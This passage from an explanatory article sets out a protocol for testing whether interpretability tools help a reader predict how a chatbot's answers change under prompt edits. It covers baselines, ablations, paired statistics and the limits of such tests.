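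4. **Predict unseen edits.** A colleague who hasn't seen the pipeline's results writes several edits to the prompt, such as deleting "cheap" or changing the itinerary's Tuesday to Thursday. The colleague runs each edit many times and draws one at random. The reader then predicts whether that edit changes the answer, which makes this a test of counterfactual simulatability.
5. **Compare with a reader who has no tools.** A fresh copy of the same language model makes the same prediction from the transcript alone.
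6. **Remove and swap.** The team repeats the test with each tool removed in turn, and again with all the tools' results taken from a different prompt.
7. **Report every failure.** All 200 outputs stay in the results, including those where a tool crashed or the pipeline found nothing.

The second step protects against hindsight bias. If the pipeline highlights "cheap", the team can't later claim to have been surprised, and if it highlights the itinerary, the team can't dismiss it as a detail. The rival explanation also helps the team choose which edits to make. Deleting "cheap" should change the advice if the first explanation is right, and changing the itinerary should change it if the second is.

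Researchers often leave out the fifth step. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) noted in *TWO4TWO* that many studies with human readers had no baseline, so they measured one. They trained an image classifier on pictures of two invented animals and planted two biases, one towards colour and one towards rotation. Thirty people saw example pictures arranged by the classifier's score, without any generated explanation. Of these, 43% identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. A tool would have to beat those figures to show that it helps.

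#### Reading the paired result

Both readers judge the same 200 claims, one for each output. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Right without the pipeline | Wrong without the pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right with the pipeline** | 118 | 30 |
| **Wrong with the pipeline** | 14 | 38 |

The reader with the pipeline was right about 148 claims (74%) and the reader without it about 132 (66%), a gain of 8 percentage points. The 156 claims where both readers were right or both were wrong don't help show whether the pipeline made a difference. Of the other 44, 30 were right only with the pipeline and 14 only without it. If the pipeline made no difference, each of the 44 would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would occur with probability $p \approx 0.02$. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

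Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the team had compared 148 out of 200 with 132 out of 200 as if they came from two separate sets of outputs, $p$ would have been about 0.08. Even with pairing, 200 outputs give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval for the gain of about 2 to 14 points. A test of this size would miss a true gain of 8 points about a third of the time.

The team should also report the accuracy of a simple rule, such as always predicting that the edit won't change the answer. If 75% of the edits leave the answer unchanged, that rule is more accurate than both readers.

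#### Which part of the pipeline helped

The sixth step could produce results like these.

| What the reader had | Claims right, out of 200 |
| --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 132 |
| Whole pipeline | 148 |
| Pipeline without input attribution | 134 |
| Pipeline without the sparse autoencoder | 146 |
| Pipeline without retrieval | 149 |
| Whole pipeline, results from another prompt | 130 |

Here nearly all of the gain depends on input attribution. Differences of one or two claims are noise, so there is no evidence that the other two tools contribute. However, removing one tool at a time can hide a contribution. If the sparse autoencoder and retrieval both point to the itinerary, removing either one changes nothing because the other still supplies the clue. Running each tool alone, or removing two at once, would reveal such a contribution. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false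 positive, so the plan names one main comparison.

The swapped results test whether the reader benefits from what the tools found or just from having more to read. If the reader had also reached 148 with results from another prompt, the gain would have come from something else, such as instructions that made it think for longer. The swap should be hard to spot, so results from a conversation about a different train journey make a better control than results from one about a lost suitcase, which the reader could ignore.

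*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that a good score doesn't prove that a reader used the evidence. Chen examined stored results from the kind of marked-word test that Heap and colleagues used. A rule that ignored the label and only counted the marked words scored 0.969, while the language models that read the labels scored 0.838. The rule worked because the software had put a different number of marks on texts where the feature was inactive, and the rule used that number. Another rule, which used only the marks, scored 0.902 on new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

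Chen found no evidence that the language models had used this shortcut. Still, a score that a rule can match without using the label isn't evidence about the label. In a related test without such clues, one model used a label to predict how active the feature would be on each word. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 with the right label and 0.013 with shuffled labels. Under Chen's standard, which also works for pipelines, the real explanation must score higher than every rule that ignores the explanation, and a shuffled explanation must not.

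#### Counting the failures

Leaving out cases where the pipeline finds nothing can greatly change the result. If the pipeline explains 50 of 200 outputs and 45 of those explanations are right, it is right 90% of the time when it answers, but it correctly explains only 22.5% of the outputs. Both figures are useful, and a reader who sees only the first will expect too much. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports that 52% of its analyses returned no circuit, with the share ranging from under 1% to 78% depending on the performance measure. Readers can use these numbers to see how far one measure dominates the analyses that did return a circuit.

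For the same reason, the reader in the travel company's test has to make a prediction even when the pipeline finds nothing. Otherwise the pipeline could score higher by returning no findings on the hard cases.

### What the protocol cannot settle

Prompt edits can't distinguish between mechanisms that respond to the prompt in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. Each part still produces the right output when the other is switched off, so "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" both pass the usual ablation test. Neither explanation is simpler than the other.

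Every change to the input changes A and B together, so an investigator has to intervene inside the network to separate them. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 makes the output 1, which contradicts the B-only explanation. Setting B to 1 instead contradicts the A-only explanation. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

Like CHIVE, the protocol can't test a cause in the training data or explain an output for which nobody can write a clean edit. Such outputs count as unexplained, and the gain measured on the rest may not apply to them.

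Publishing the plan in advance limits selection but doesn't eliminate it. A team could register ten plans, run them all on fresh outputs and publicise the one that worked. Readers can notice this only if the register is public and shows the other nine. The result also applies only to the chatbot version and the kind of conversations that the team tested.

Finally, an average gain doesn't show whether the explanation of one output is right. In the example, the pipeline corrected 30 of the reader's predictions but made 14 others wrong that would have been right without it. These totals don't show which group a new output belongs to, so someone explaining it would have to edit its prompt and see how the output changes.
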